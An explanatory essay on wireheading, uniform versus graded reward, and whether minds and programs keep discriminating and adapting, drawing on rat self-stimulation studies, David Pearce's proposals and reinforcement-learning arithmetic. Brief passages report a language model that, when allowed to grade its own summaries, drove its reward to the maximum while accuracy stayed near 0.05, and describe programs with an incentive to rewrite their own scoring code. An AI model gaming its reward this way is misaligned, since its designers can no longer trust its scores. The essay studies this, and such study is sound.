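# Uniform reward, wireheading and the capacity to discriminate and adapt

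## What do wireheading, uniform reward and discriminating cognition mean?

Wireheading means getting reward by acting directly on a reward system or its signal, instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. Examples are a rat that presses a lever to send current into its own brain and a computer program that writes its own score. Uniform reward is a separate condition, in which reward stays the same whatever the agent (the animal, person or program that is choosing) does. Both conditions matter for cognition because agents use differences in reward to learn which situations and actions are better than others. If those differences disappear, agents may become less able to tell things apart and change course. David Pearce, a philosopher who advocates abolishing suffering through biotechnology, touches on this in HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, where he writes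 that shifting gradients of unpleasant emotion carried information for our ancestors.

### From rats to people and programs

The psychologist James Olds joined Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University in 1953. He meant to stimulate the reticular system, a part of the midbrain that helps control sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed. According to Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), Olds was using a hand-held button to deliver quarter-second bursts of current when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. On the second day he drew the rat to another corner within five minutes by giving it a burst for each step in that direction. He could then steer it to almost any spot in the box.

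The next step was to let rats stimulate their own brains. Olds and Milner (1954) published the first results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*. Their rats spent three hours in a box where pressing a lever sent current to the brain, and thirty minutes with the current off. The first animal Olds tried in such a box learned to press the lever within two to five minutes and then stimulated itself about once every five seconds. When he turned off the current, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. It started pressing again after he gave it a single shock.

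This procedure, in which an animal works for electrical pulses to its own brain, is called intracranial self-stimulation (ICSS). Animals will work for stimulation at many brain sites, but Morgado-Bernal and Segura-Torres (2022) write in *Intracranial Self-Stimulation and Memory in Rats* that the behaviour is easiest to produce, most persistent and fastest in the medial forebrain bundle, a fibre tract that passes through the lateral hypothalamus.

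Taylor (2012), in *Wireheading*, traces the word "wireheading" to Larry Niven's Known Space stories, one of which, from 1969, concerns a man who seems to have starved to death while stimulating the pleasure centre of his brain. Surgeons had by then put electrodes into real patients. Taylor dates Robert Heath's operations on 26 people at Tulane University to 1950–52, before the McGill rat experiments that supplied the popular picture of a wirehead. The physiologist José Delgado, in a text HedWeb publishes as *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, describes patients who used portable stimulators to treat their own depressive states, with apparent success.

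Writers on artificial intelligence then applied the term to machines. Tomasik (2014) uses it for any faking of reward signals by an organism or a program, such as a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. He expects wireheading to depend on what the agent pursues. A program that maximises the reward figure it will report has a strong incentive to rewrite the code that produces the figure. But a program with goals about the outside world would judge the rewrite by those goals and see that the change would stop it working towards them. Tomasik says this is speculation and that experiments might overturn it.

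Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define wireheading more narrowly, as one kind of reward hacking, which is the exploitation of flaws in a program's reward. Wireheading interferes with the measurement itself, while some other reward hacking exploits a badly chosen target and leaves the measurement intact.

### Three things that share the name "reward"

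For an experimental psychologist, reward is whatever reinforces behaviour. *A new approach to assess gambling-like behavior in laboratory rats* gives the standard definition of a reinforcer as a stimulus that makes an action more likely to recur when the stimulus depends on that action. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) measured this effect by counting how often rats stepped on a pedal that could deliver electric current to the brain. With no current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in their first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or fewer after that. With a rewarding current, the count rose to 200 or more an hour, and at the best sites to several thousand.

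The second meaning is felt pleasure, which a count of presses does not establish. In a passage reproduced in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, Olds and Milner call stimulation rewarding "in the sense that the experimental animal will stimulate itself", which describes behaviour rather than feeling. The later *Optical Intracranial Self-Stimulation (oICSS)* uses "brain stimulation reward" for the pleasurable experience and "ICSS" for the behaviour that brings it about, and it credits Olds and Milner with the idea that current could give rats such experiences. People can report what they feel, and Delgado observed pleasurable sensations in three patients with epilepsy. Even so, wanting something may be separate from enjoying it. Pearce notes that some investigators attribute wanting to dopamine in the brain's mesolimbic pathway and pleasure itself mainly to opioid signals. On that view,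 a rat could press thousands of times an hour because it strongly wants the next pulse, without enjoying it to the same degree.

In machine learning, reward is a number, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that this number tends to rise. The arithmetic doesn't require the program to feel anything. Africa and Ting distinguish the implemented reward, the number the program receives, from the intended reward, the quality the designer cares about. Wireheading makes the implemented reward diverge from the intended reward.

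Evidence about one of these three does not apply to another without further argument. If a program in training stops improving once its rewards stop varying, that does not show that a person in a steadily good mood would stop learning, which would have to be tested separately. The person might feel equally well all day and still get plenty of information about which actions succeed.

### Uniform, self-supplied and ceiling reward

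Rats that pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains got far more reward from some actions than from others, so they are not an example of constant bliss or uniform reward. In Olds's experiments, rats with an electrode in the posterior hypothalamus pressed the pedal about 5,000 times an hour when it delivered stimulation, whereas rats pressed a pedal that delivered none five times an hour or fewer. The reward contrast, meaning the difference in reward between the actions or outcomes being compared, was therefore very large. Rats would also cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next pedal, and they tolerated far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food tolerated for a meal.

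This rat has self-supplied reward, meaning that it can reward itself with one easy action while its other actions bring less reward. Animals in this situation quickly learn a firm preference. In one of the early McGill tests, Olds put a hungry rat on a T-shaped platform with food at the end of both arms, and stimulated it at a point halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point, always stopped there and never went on to the food. This behaviour was bad for its nutrition but highly selective, which would be hard to explain if the rat had lost the ability to tell one place from another.

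To make the stimulation uniform, an experimenter would have to deliver the same pulses whether the rat pressed the pedal, slept, ate or explored. The pedal would then be no more rewarding than any other part of the box. Only the pulses would be uniform, however, since food would still satisfy hunger and a painful shock would still hurt. Complete uniformity would probably be very difficult to produce in a living animal, although it is easy to program.

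In a third case, ceiling reward, reward has reached the top of its scale, so a better outcome brings no more of it. Olds may have found an animal example when he raised the current to rats' brains in steps of 10 microamperes. When the electrodes were in the diagonal band of Broca, a small structure in the forebrain, the rate of pedal pressing jumped to its full level at 10 microamperes and stayed there up to 150. One rat gave the same result every day for eight months. Olds inferred that the weakest effective current already excited all the reward cells within reach, and that stronger currents spread only into neutral tissue. But press rate measures reward only indirectly and can level off for other reasons. A ceiling also removes contrast only among the outcomes that reach it, and the rats still preferred a live pedal to a dead one.

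| Condition | Animal example | Artificial example | Remaining reward contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform reward | A rat receives the same pulses whatever it does | A program receives 1 at every step for every action | None |
| Self-supplied reward | A rat presses a pedal for pulses (Olds) | A language model receives its own grade as reward (Africa and Ting) | Between the easy action and all others |
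| Ceiling reward | A rat presses equally fast for 10 and 150 microamperes (Olds) | A marking program gives full marks to good and excellent answers alike | Between outcomes at the ceiling and outcomes below it |

Wireheading and uniform reward can overlap, which is one reason people confuse them. When Africa and Ting let a small language model grade its own summaries of news articles and used the grade as its reward, the reward climbed to nearly 1.0, the maximum, while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. From then on the model received almost the same reward every time, although a lower grade would still have given it a lower reward.

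### How experimenters measure discrimination and flexibility

Discrimination means responding differently to stimuli or situations that call for different responses. In a typical test, one of two cues leads to a reward or an escape, and the experimenter counts errors. Morgado-Bernal and Segura-Torres describe a version in the Morris water maze, a pool in which rats learn to swim to a platform. In that version, researchers also recorded how direct a route each rat took. ICSS boxes often contain a simpler test, a second lever that does nothing. An animal that discriminates will press the lever that delivers stimulation and neglect the other.

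Cognitive flexibility means changing a learned response when circumstances change. It is usually tested with reversal learning, in which the experimenter swaps the rewarded and unrewarded choices. Olds tried this informally on his first rat. After it learned to turn right on the T-shaped platform for stimulation, he moved the stimulation to the left turn. The rat eventually switched "with some guidance from the experimenter". One rat that had help is weak evidence of how well self-stimulating animals adapt, but it does show that brain stimulation can work as the reward in reversal learning.

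Another approach is to change how much an animal values an outcome. An experimenter might feed a rat until it is full and then see whether it still works for food. Olds found that a rat's appetite for stimulation often varied with drives such as hunger, much as its appetite for ordinary rewards does. Cutting off the current is an extreme form of the same test, and the rat that gave up after seven presses adjusted promptly.

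Exploration, which means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know, is harder to interpret. After its first shock at one of the best sites, a rat would sniff in every corner and handle whatever lay in its path. Once it had pressed the pedal two or three times, it "ceased to wander". The corresponding measure in an artificial agent is policy entropy. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation, and its entropy is highest when every action is equally likely. Low exploration may be sensible for an agent that has found the best action available, but it becomes a problem if a better action becomes available later and the agent never tries it.

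All of these tests measure performance, which can fall while ability remains. A rat that gets the same pulses for every choice has no reason to choose carefully, so a poor score would not show that it can no longer tell two cues apart. To find out, the experimenter has to reward the choices differently again and see how quickly the rat's score recovers.

### Why a predictable reward stops teaching

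Many learning algorithms estimate value, which is the total reward the agent can expect from now on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor, γ, sets how much less they count. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 a step after that. An agent that receives 1 at every step forever therefore has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

The agent learns this value from its prediction errors. The prediction error is the reward received, plus the discounted value of what comes next, minus the value that the agent expected:

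prediction error = reward + γ × next value − expected value

Suppose the agent begins by expecting no reward. Its first reward gives an error of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so it raises its estimate. When the estimate reaches 5, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = 0.5. At the correct value of 10, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, so the agent stops adjusting its estimate even though it still receives a reward of 1 at every step.

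An agent whose error is zero still responds to change. If the reward dropped to 0 at the next step, the error would be 0 + 9 − 10 = −1, the same size as the first error. Something similar may happen in the brain. Morgado-Bernal and Segura-Torres report that the dopamine release evoked by stimulation diminishes during ICSS, and they mention a suggestion that dopamine has more to do with novelty or the prediction of reward than with reward itself. The rats keep pressing, so a shrinking dopamine response does not mean that the stimulation has stopped reinforcing them.

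An algorithm can decide which actions to favour by using the advantage, which is how much better an action did than a baseline. Africa and Ting used a running average of past rewards as the baseline and subtracted it from each new reward. Under a uniform reward of 1, the average settles at 1, so every action has an advantage of zero and the reward gives the algorithm no basis for preferring one action to another.

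Under self-supplied reward, actions differ in value. Suppose the easy action gives a reward of 1 and the best honest action gives 0.2, again with γ at 0.9. An agent that always takes the easy action has a value of 10. If it tries the honest action once and then goes back, it gets 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2, so the honest action has an advantage of −0.8. Africa and Ting prove that when the easy action is always available and always gives the maximum reward of 1, its value exceeds that of any honest action by at least 1 minus the highest honest reward, whatever the discount factor. While the agent keeps to the easy action, its prediction error is zero, as it is under uniform reward. But if it tries something else, it receives a clear signal to go back, which it would not under uniform reward.

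## Why might uniform bliss make a mind less discerning, and would graded bliss avoid it?

As a teenager, David Pearce thought that wireheading could make everyone perpetually happy, since animals seem to develop no tolerance to electrical stimulation of their reward systems. He later gave up this plan for one in which happiness still varies with events. Sosis and Pearce (2022), in *What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher?*, give his reason in four words: "Information-sensitivity must be conserved." The argument behind this is spread over several of his texts, and it runs roughly as follows:

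1. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings carry information about what is better or worse for the creature that has them.
2. A feeling that never varies carries no such information.
3. Discernment and flexible action depend on that information.
4. A creature in uniform bliss would therefore lose its discernment and flexibility.

Pearce's fullest treatment is BLTC's *Life in the Far North*, an essay on one of his websites. It opens with a warning from the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert about a pill that would make people permanently happy. Gilbert compares emotion to a compass and thinks a compass stuck on north is worthless. Pearce agrees that people need a working compass, at least for now, but doesn't think it has to include suffering.

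### Do feelings carry information?

Pearce bases the first step on evolution. In his wirehead essay on HedWeb, he writes that emotions such as fear and disgust carried information that helped our ancestors reproduce. To be useful in this way, a feeling had to be attached to something in the world and linked to movement. Fear of a snake makes a person step away from it, whereas fear of nothing in particular gives them no direction to move in.

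This is plausible, but it doesn't make feelings accurate. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, so a feeling could help genes spread and still be a poor guide to a good life. Overall mood is an especially unreliable measure of how well things are going. Pearce points out that hyperthymic people, whose normal mood is unusually high, seem to others to see things as better than they are, while people with chronic depression may think everyone else is deluded. Yet both groups have better and worse days and can use the difference as a guide.

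The second step is that an unchanging mood carries no information. If someone's mood has four equally common levels, learning the current level provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. If it has only one level, learning it provides log₂ 1 = 0 bits, whether that level is ecstasy or misery. Pearce likewise writes in HedWeb's *Hypermotivation* that uniform happiness is no more educative than uniform despair, and that a person, or even a civilisation, with completely stable emotions could get stuck on "a sub-optimal plateau of bliss".

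But the arithmetic covers only the information that mood used to carry. A person whose mood never changed would still get information from their eyes, ears and memory, so the argument depends mostly on its third step.

### Could a mind discriminate without differences in feeling?

Pearce uses an analogy with humour to show that discernment depends on varying feelings. In 1998, neuroscientists at the University of California found a small region in the left supplementary motor area of the brain where electrical stimulation made a person laugh and find everything funny. Pearce imagines a pill with the same effect. People who took it would laugh as much at a terrible pun as at great literary wit, so they would seem to lack critical discernment.

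The analogy is stronger for preference than for perception. Someone who had taken the pill could presumably still tell a pun from a play and remember who wrote each, but they could no longer rank the two by how funny they were. Uniform bliss might likewise leave people able to notice differences while removing one of their reasons to care about them.

Machine learning offers a way to separate these abilities. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, distinguish model-free programs, which learn only how valuable each action is, from model-based programs, which also learn how their actions change the situation. A model-based program that wanders at random through a maze where every step earns a reward of 1 can still learn that a left turn leads to a window. It does so by comparing where it expected to be with where it ended up, which doesn't involve reward. The program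 has no reason to go to the window, but if it later learned of a larger reward there, it could plan a route at once. A model-free program would have to learn the new values by trial and error.

So perception and learning the layout of the world need not depend on differences in reward, at least in a program. Curiosity is harder to classify. If people investigate new things because discovery feels good, uniform bliss would remove that motive, since discovering nothing would feel just as good. If curiosity can work without pleasure, it might survive. The distinction between wanting and enjoying makes the second possibility credible but doesn't establish it.

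Pearce accepts that signals could function without being felt. In *Life in the Far North* he suggests that future people may not need any dips in wellbeing, because machines and neural prostheses could take over the functions that unpleasant and mediocre feelings serve now. In posts collected by HedWeb (2026), he writes that unvarying wellbeing would mean ending the signalling role of feeling altogether, perhaps by "offloading everything onto insentient AI". He calls this more radical than the change he proposes. He also believes that the chess program Stockfish feels nothing, although it outplays every human. On his view, then, discrimination does not require feeling in general. The third step applies to creatures like us, in which feelings happen to provide much of the signalling.

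Offloading would still have to connect the signal to action. Suppose a woman in uniform bliss rests her hand on a hot stove and a prosthesis detects the heat. If the device pulls her hand away, she is safe, but the device has done the discriminating and deciding. If it only alerts her, she needs some reason to prefer an unburnt hand, since a burnt one feels just as good. She might move it because she believes her body is worth protecting. Pearce would probably doubt that such a belief could be enough, since he writes in another collection of posts on HedWeb that nothing would matter without hedonic tone, the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experience. Someone who thinks people can value things independently of how they feel has less reason to accept his argument against uniform bliss.

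### Would a blissful mind get stuck?

Some of Pearce's remarks suggest that constant pleasure would be less dulling than the argument implies. In the wirehead essay he writes that people can get bored of any object of desire, but that stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres "never palls". He is replying to the worry that lifelong bliss would become tedious. His reply doesn't help much with flexibility, because boredom is one of the things that prompt people to leave a mediocre activity and look for a better one, and a person who could not be bored would lack that prompt.

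His remark about dopamine better supports the case for bliss. He writes that even crude drugs that raise dopamine tend to increase exploration, willpower and the range of things an animal finds rewarding. *Life in the Far North* adds that greater wellbeing usually strengthens motivation, whereas depression often brings helplessness and monotonous behaviour. If so, a happier person might try more things and learn more from them.

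*Wireheading Done Right*, an essay defending carefully designed permanent happiness, gives a less optimistic account of this kind of euphoria. It describes an excessive interest in a few rewarding activities as a common effect of stimulant addiction, deep brain stimulation and mania. People on methamphetamine, for instance, often repeat one pleasant task for tens of hours, and the drug reinforces whatever they are doing.

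Pearce reports a similar narrowing in animals. Rats and monkeys with unlimited access to cocaine do almost nothing but press for more, lose up to 40% of their body weight and die within a month. Animals with unlimited heroin still eat and sleep. The effects of pleasure on exploration therefore seem to depend on the drug, and perhaps on the dose and the setting. None of these cases involves uniform reward, however. Animals pressing the cocaine lever, like those pressing the pedal in Olds's experiments, supply their own reward.

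### What are gradients of bliss?

Pearce proposes instead that experience always be pleasant, but more or less so depending on circumstances. David Hume described something similar in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), in a passage that Pearce reproduces. Hume imagined animals that always felt pleasure. When they were thirsty, hungry or tired, they would feel less pleasure instead of pain, and the drop would be enough to make them look for water, food or rest.

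Pearce compares graded bliss to lovemaking, which has peaks and dips but is generally pleasurable throughout. He thinks genetic engineering could extend this pattern to all of life and eventually make the worst moments better than today's best. He cites people with extreme hyperthymia as present-day evidence. Pearce and Joy (2025), in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, mention Jo Cameron, a woman whose genetic mutations leave her with almost no pain or anxiety, and call for researchers to look for hidden drawbacks in people who are "innately but not uniformly happy". Such people show that a high average mood can coexist with variation, but there are too few of them, and they are too unusual, to show how well a whole population would function in that state or whether experience could stay pleasant without exception.

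A common objection is that pleasure needs pain. *The Other Side of Happiness* gives the example of a hot spa, which feels much better after a freezing pool than after a lukewarm bath. Pearce replies that the two don't have to balance, since some people live with chronic pain or lifelong depression and get no matching amount of pleasure. That is a good answer to the claim that pleasure is impossible without pain, but it leaves open the weaker claim that sharp contrasts produce stronger pleasures, which the spa example supports. However, neither the lukewarm bath nor the hot spa hurts, and the bather can still tell which is better.

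Pearce writes of "truncating the axis at the nasty end" and extending it at the pleasant end. If he meant truncation literally, every experience that is now unpleasant would feel neutral. A scratch at −1 and a serious burn at −10 would both become 0, and the person would have no felt reason to treat the burn first. His proposal works better if the whole scale moves upwards, so that the burn still feels worse than the scratch.

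### Does raising every reward change the best choice?

The simplest version of this change replaces each reward r with ar + b. The number a scales the differences between rewards, and b shifts every reward by the same amount. If a is positive, the best policy stays the same in an endless task with discounted rewards.

To see why, take any policy and call the rewards that it earns r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of the policy is the average, over everything that might happen, of

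V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

After the change, its value is

V′ = (ar₀ + b) + γ(ar₁ + b) + γ²(ar₂ + b) + …

Collecting the terms with a and the terms with b gives

V′ = aV + b(1 + γ + γ² + …) = aV + b/(1 − γ)

The last term is the same for every policy, so adding it doesn't change their ranking. Multiplying by a positive number a doesn't either. The policy with the highest V therefore also has the highest V′.

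Suppose that one of Hume's animals earns 1 per step if it drinks when thirsty and −2 per step if it ignores its thirst. With γ at 0.9, the two policies are worth 10 and −20. If a is 0.5 and b is 8, the rewards become 8.5 and 7, both very pleasant, and the policies are worth 85 and 70. Drinking is still better. When a falls to zero, bliss becomes uniform. Both policies then earn 8 per step and are worth 80, so the animal has no reason to drink.

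This result supports Pearce's claim that guidance comes from differences in wellbeing and doesn't require suffering. The result holds only if the same a and b apply to every experience. A drug that lifted bad experiences more than good ones could keep every outcome in the same order and still change decisions that involve risk. For example, a person might choose between a guaranteed 4 and a coin toss for 0 or 10. The toss is better on average, at 5. If the drug turns 0 into 8, 4 into 9.5 and 10 into 10, the guaranteed option gives 9.5 and the toss averages only 9. The drug has made losing much less bad, but it has also made the guaranteed option almost as good as winning, so the person now prefers the guaranteed option.

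### When would an added bonus change it?

The derivation also fails if the agent can affect how long the task lasts. Suppose a program can either finish a task in one step for a reward of 1 or wait ten steps and earn nothing, with no discounting. Finishing is better, but adding a bonus of 1 to the reward at every step reverses this, because finishing then earns 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting earns 10.

This happens because the bonus no longer adds the same amount to every policy. In a task with T steps and no discounting, it adds b × T, and T depends on what the agent does. Discounting reduces the problem here but doesn't remove it, since with γ at 0.9 the ten idle steps are still worth about 6.5. A constant penalty has the opposite effect and can make an agent quit early. One remedy is to keep giving the bonus after the task ends. Over ten steps, the program that finishes at once then gets 2 + 9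 = 11, compared with 10 for idling.

People can also affect how long they live, so a higher baseline of happiness could change their choices. Suppose a climber expects 40 more years with a wellbeing of 1 per year. If a climb adds 3 but carries a 5% risk of death, the expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2, so the climb is worth doing. If biotechnology raised her wellbeing to 10 per year and the climb still added 3, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 400 = 20, and she should stay at home. Pearce expects something like this, writing that richer happiness heightens the urge to preserve oneself. In the program, the bonus leads to a mistake because its designer wanted the task finished, but the climber's caution may be reasonable because she has more to lose.

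### Is a raised reward as easy to learn from?

Even when the best policy stays the same, it may become harder to learn. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a loop of three states, in which moving from A to B earns 3 and the other moves earn nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the values of the three states are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. With γ at 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The gap between the best and worst states is about 2 in both cases, but a 5% error in the values grows from about 0.5 to about 5, which is more than enough to hide the gap.

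Adding a constant c to every reward has a similar effect, because it raises every value by c/(1 − γ). Naik and colleagues found that standard learning methods performed much worse after such a shift. They proposed reward centering, which subtracts the average reward before learning, and methods that used it were unaffected.

They also tested how fast a program could estimate values in a row of seven states, over 50,000 steps and 50 runs. In that test, the constant part of the reward slowed learning but didn't stop it. Without centering, the estimates started much further from the truth but eventually became as accurate as those of a program that knew the average reward from the start.

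However, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) notes that a simple running average of reward can fail when a program learns about one policy while following another. For example, if the program acts at random to gather experience, its average reward will reflect the random actions instead of the policy it is evaluating.

Raising every reward can also make a learner settle on an action too early. Suppose a program starts by estimating every action's reward at 0 and always chooses the action with the highest estimate. Action A gives a reward of −1 and action B gives 1. If the program tries A first, its estimate for A drops below 0, so it tries B and stays there. If both rewards are 10 higher, trying A first raises its estimate for A above 0, so it keeps choosing A and never tries B, which would give 11 instead of 9. This is a simple model of Pearce's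 sub-optimal plateau, and it can occur even though the difference between the actions is as large as before. The program would avoid it if its initial estimates also rose by 10, or if it subtracted 10 from each reward before learning.

### Can wellbeing stay high and still be informative?

Subtracting the average reward works well for a program, and people seem to do something similar with their happiness. They get used to improvements in their lives, a tendency known as the hedonic treadmill, and they compare themselves with others. But if felt happiness is what remains after the subtraction, a mind can learn well from good fortune only by enjoying it less.

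In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker model happiness as a measuring instrument that people use to rank possible actions. The instrument has a limited range and can't register very small differences. So in their model, evolution favours happiness that measures success against a benchmark, which moves as a person's prospects change. The benchmark can move through habituation and through comparison with peers.

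Suppose that happiness runs from 0 to 10, that people can't feel differences smaller than 0.5, and that success in life runs from 0 to 100. On a fixed scale, each noticeable step of happiness covers 5 points of success, so someone whose current options all lie between 60 and 70 has only two steps with which to compare them. If the whole happiness scale adjusts to cover only that interval, they have 20 steps and can make much finer choices.

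Graded bliss would also make people less discerning if happiness had to stay between 8 and 10 on the same scale, because that range has only four noticeable steps. Life would be pleasant and people could still make broad distinctions, but they would miss finer ones. Pearce would presumably raise the top of the scale as well as the bottom, so that happiness ran from 10 to 20 and kept all its steps. He thinks that genes set the present ceiling and that genetic engineering could lift it. The formal argument allows for a higher range, but it can't show that brains could reach it.

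Dubey and colleagues tested the benefits of habituation and comparison in simulated agents. They gave each agent a reward with three weighted parts: the task reward, its difference from what the agent expected, and its difference from an aspiration level. They searched for the weights and aspiration level that earned the most task reward in different environments. In many environments, agents with the added parts learned faster and did much better than agents given only the task reward, especially where rewards were rare or changed over time.

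In their study, Dubey and colleagues treated the combined reward as the agent's momentary happiness. By this measure, the better learners were less happy. The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent with γ at 0.9 has only one action, which always gives a task reward of 1, and the agent gives equal weight to the task reward and to the difference between that reward and what it expected. Its happiness is 2 at first, when it expects nothing, and falls to about 0.18 as its expectations rise, although the task reward stays the same.

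Comparison instead helped by encouraging the agents to explore, since an agent whose rewards fell short of its aspirations had a reason to try something else. In an endless task, subtracting a fixed aspiration level can't change the best policy, as the derivation above shows, so any benefit has to come from how the agent searches for that policy. But agents did poorly when their aspirations were too high, and when many of the options were similar, they stayed dissatisfied without improving.

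These simulations show that relative happiness can be useful, but they don't show that a good learner has to be less happy. The agents are less happy because the simulations treat the learning signal and happiness as the same number. If a programmer added 10 to the happiness figure and left the learning signal alone, the agent would behave exactly as before. The important question for Pearce's proposal is whether a brain could separate the two in this way.

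Recordings from dopamine neurons give some reason to think part of the brain's reward system responds to relative values. Philippe Tobler, Christopher Fiorillo and Wolfram Schultz studied these neurons in monkeys for *Adaptive Coding of Reward Value by Dopamine Neurons* (2005). When a cue indicated which amounts of a drink were possible, the neurons' responses shifted according to the expected amount. Their sensitivity adjusted to the spread of the possible amounts, so a small difference could produce a strong response when the range was narrow.

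Rescaling of this kind would help a person make fine distinctions within a narrow band of pleasant experiences. It might also make the band feel ordinary, because the responses adjust to what the person expects. But dopamine may have more to do with wanting and learning than with enjoyment, so the neurons could adapt while the person still felt very good.

The lasting differences between people's moods suggest that adaptation doesn't bring everyone back to the same level. *Wireheading Done Right* describes a statistical model in which each person's mood fluctuates around a "home base" and tends to return to it. The model estimates the home base and the size of the fluctuations separately for each person. Raising the home base without shrinking the fluctuations would be the biological equivalent of increasing b while keeping a the same. Pearce acknowledges in *Life in the Far North* that no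 licensed antidepressant reliably produces permanent bliss, whether graded or constant.

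## Can animals still discriminate and adapt when their reward system is stimulated?

The choices rats and mice make show whether they still notice differences and respond to change. Experimenters have tested this both while stimulation is available and after it has ended. Testing at both times matters because an animal that ignores food in favour of a stimulation lever may still be able to learn and discriminate. In nearly all of these experiments the animals trigger the reward themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about uniform bliss.

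### Will animals give up food or accept pain?

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, found that food-deprived rats that could press a bar for food gave it up for rewarding brain stimulation when both were available.

Like the hungry rat that Olds tested on a T-shaped platform, these rats still chose selectively, though their choices were dangerous. If a burst of current is worth 5 to a rat and a food pellet is worth 1, choosing the current every time is correct given those values. The mistake is in the values, which leave out the harm that hunger will do later.

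Rats don't always prefer stimulation to sugar. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) gave five food-restricted rats one lever for stimulation and another for one or two sugar pellets. They tried five pulse frequencies, the highest of which made a rat press at almost its maximum rate. Depending on the frequency and the number of pellets, the rats either preferred sugar or had no clear preference.

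The procedure may explain part of the difference. McMurray and colleagues used the lowest current that kept each rat pressing at least 40 times in 50 seconds, and each choice earned only one half-second burst. A rat that could press freely for a stronger current might have chosen differently. Five rats are too few to establish what rats generally prefer, but the result shows that access to stimulation doesn't always make an animal indifferent to food.

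Punishment is a harder test of flexibility, because an action that used to bring only reward now also brings pain. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* reports an experiment that used optogenetics, a method that makes selected neurons respond to light. Mice poked their noses into a hole to turn on a laser that stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, part of the midbrain. Then, in one-hour tests on three days, every third stimulation came with a half-second, 0.2-milliampere shock to the feet.

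A statistical analysis sorted the mice into two groups according to their behaviour in the last two tests. One group quickly cut down on the laser, while the other kept seeking it. Pascoli and colleagues reported a similar split in 2015 and 2018, in which some but not all mice kept stimulating their dopamine neurons despite punishment.

During training, the persistent mice were as selective as the others, since both groups poked an inactive hole about equally often. Both groups also gave up at similar points in a test that kept raising the number of pokes needed for each stimulation, so by that measure the persistent mice didn't want the laser more. But the groups had worked for it differently, and the experimenters suggest that this history influenced how they later responded to punishment.

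A mouse that persisted may have been unable to change its behaviour, or it may have found the stimulation worth the pain, since two out of three stimulations were still free of shocks. An experiment could test this by adding another hole that gave the same stimulation without shocks. A mouse that moved to the new hole would show that it could still tell the options apart and change its behaviour.

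Animals also adjust to less painful changes. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) trained mice to press a lever for laser stimulation of dopamine neurons in another part of the midbrain. The mice didn't slow down the way animals working for food do when they have eaten enough. But when the number of presses needed for each stimulation changed, the mice changed their rate of pressing to match, apparently to regulate how often the stimulation came.

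Rats can also regulate the strength of the stimulation. In the experiment shown in *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1*, two rats each had two levers that delivered the same brief train of pulses. One lever also raised the current slightly for the next train, and the other lowered it. The levers worked in alternate five-minute periods, for six hours with one rat and four hours with the other. By switching levers from time to time, each rat kept the current within a fairly narrow range instead of driving it as high as it would go, so both rats were responding to changes in their own reward.

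### Do they lose discrimination or only narrow their choices?

Terman and Kling compared food and brain stimulation as rewards in 1968. According to the abstract reproduced in Behaviorist Book Club's *Discrimination of brightness differences by rats with food or brain-stimulation reinforcement*, they trained eight rats to press the brighter of two keys, four for food pellets and four for brain stimulation. A rat that pressed the brighter key got its reward at once and could earn more from that key for 30 seconds. If it pressed the dimmer key, it could earn nothing for the next 30 seconds.

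After seven or eight daily one-hour sessions, all eight rats made few or no errors. Some at first favoured one side, but once the experimenters had broken that habit, both groups learned equally fast. Terman and Kling then dimmed the brighter key in seven steps to find the smallest difference each rat could detect. The two groups discriminated about equally well.

With only four rats in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference, though its results make a large loss of discrimination unlikely. However, the rats got stimulation only when they chose the right key, so they had a good reason to look carefully.

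McMurray and colleagues found that rats' choices could be more accurate with stimulation than with food. They gave 13 rats a choice between two pulse frequencies and later a choice between two numbers of sugar pellets, with 11 pairs in each task. The rats chose the higher frequency more often than chance in all 11 pairs. With sugar, they reliably chose the larger number in seven pairs, but not when the choice was between three and four pellets, three and five, four and five, or five and six.

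The steps between frequencies may have been easier for the rats to notice than the steps between numbers of pellets, so this result doesn't show that stimulation made them more perceptive. Rats also fill up on sugar, so an extra pellet may matter less to them as a session goes on. In the sugar task, their preference for the larger reward was reliably above chance only in the first tenth of the session.

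Halfway through each session, McMurray and colleagues swapped the rewards on the two levers, a simple test of reversal learning. The rats sampled the new arrangement in a set of trials with one lever at a time, then chose freely again. A rat that ignored the swap and stayed with one lever would have chosen the stronger pulses only about half the time overall. The rats did better than that, so they probably adapted to the swap at least partly.

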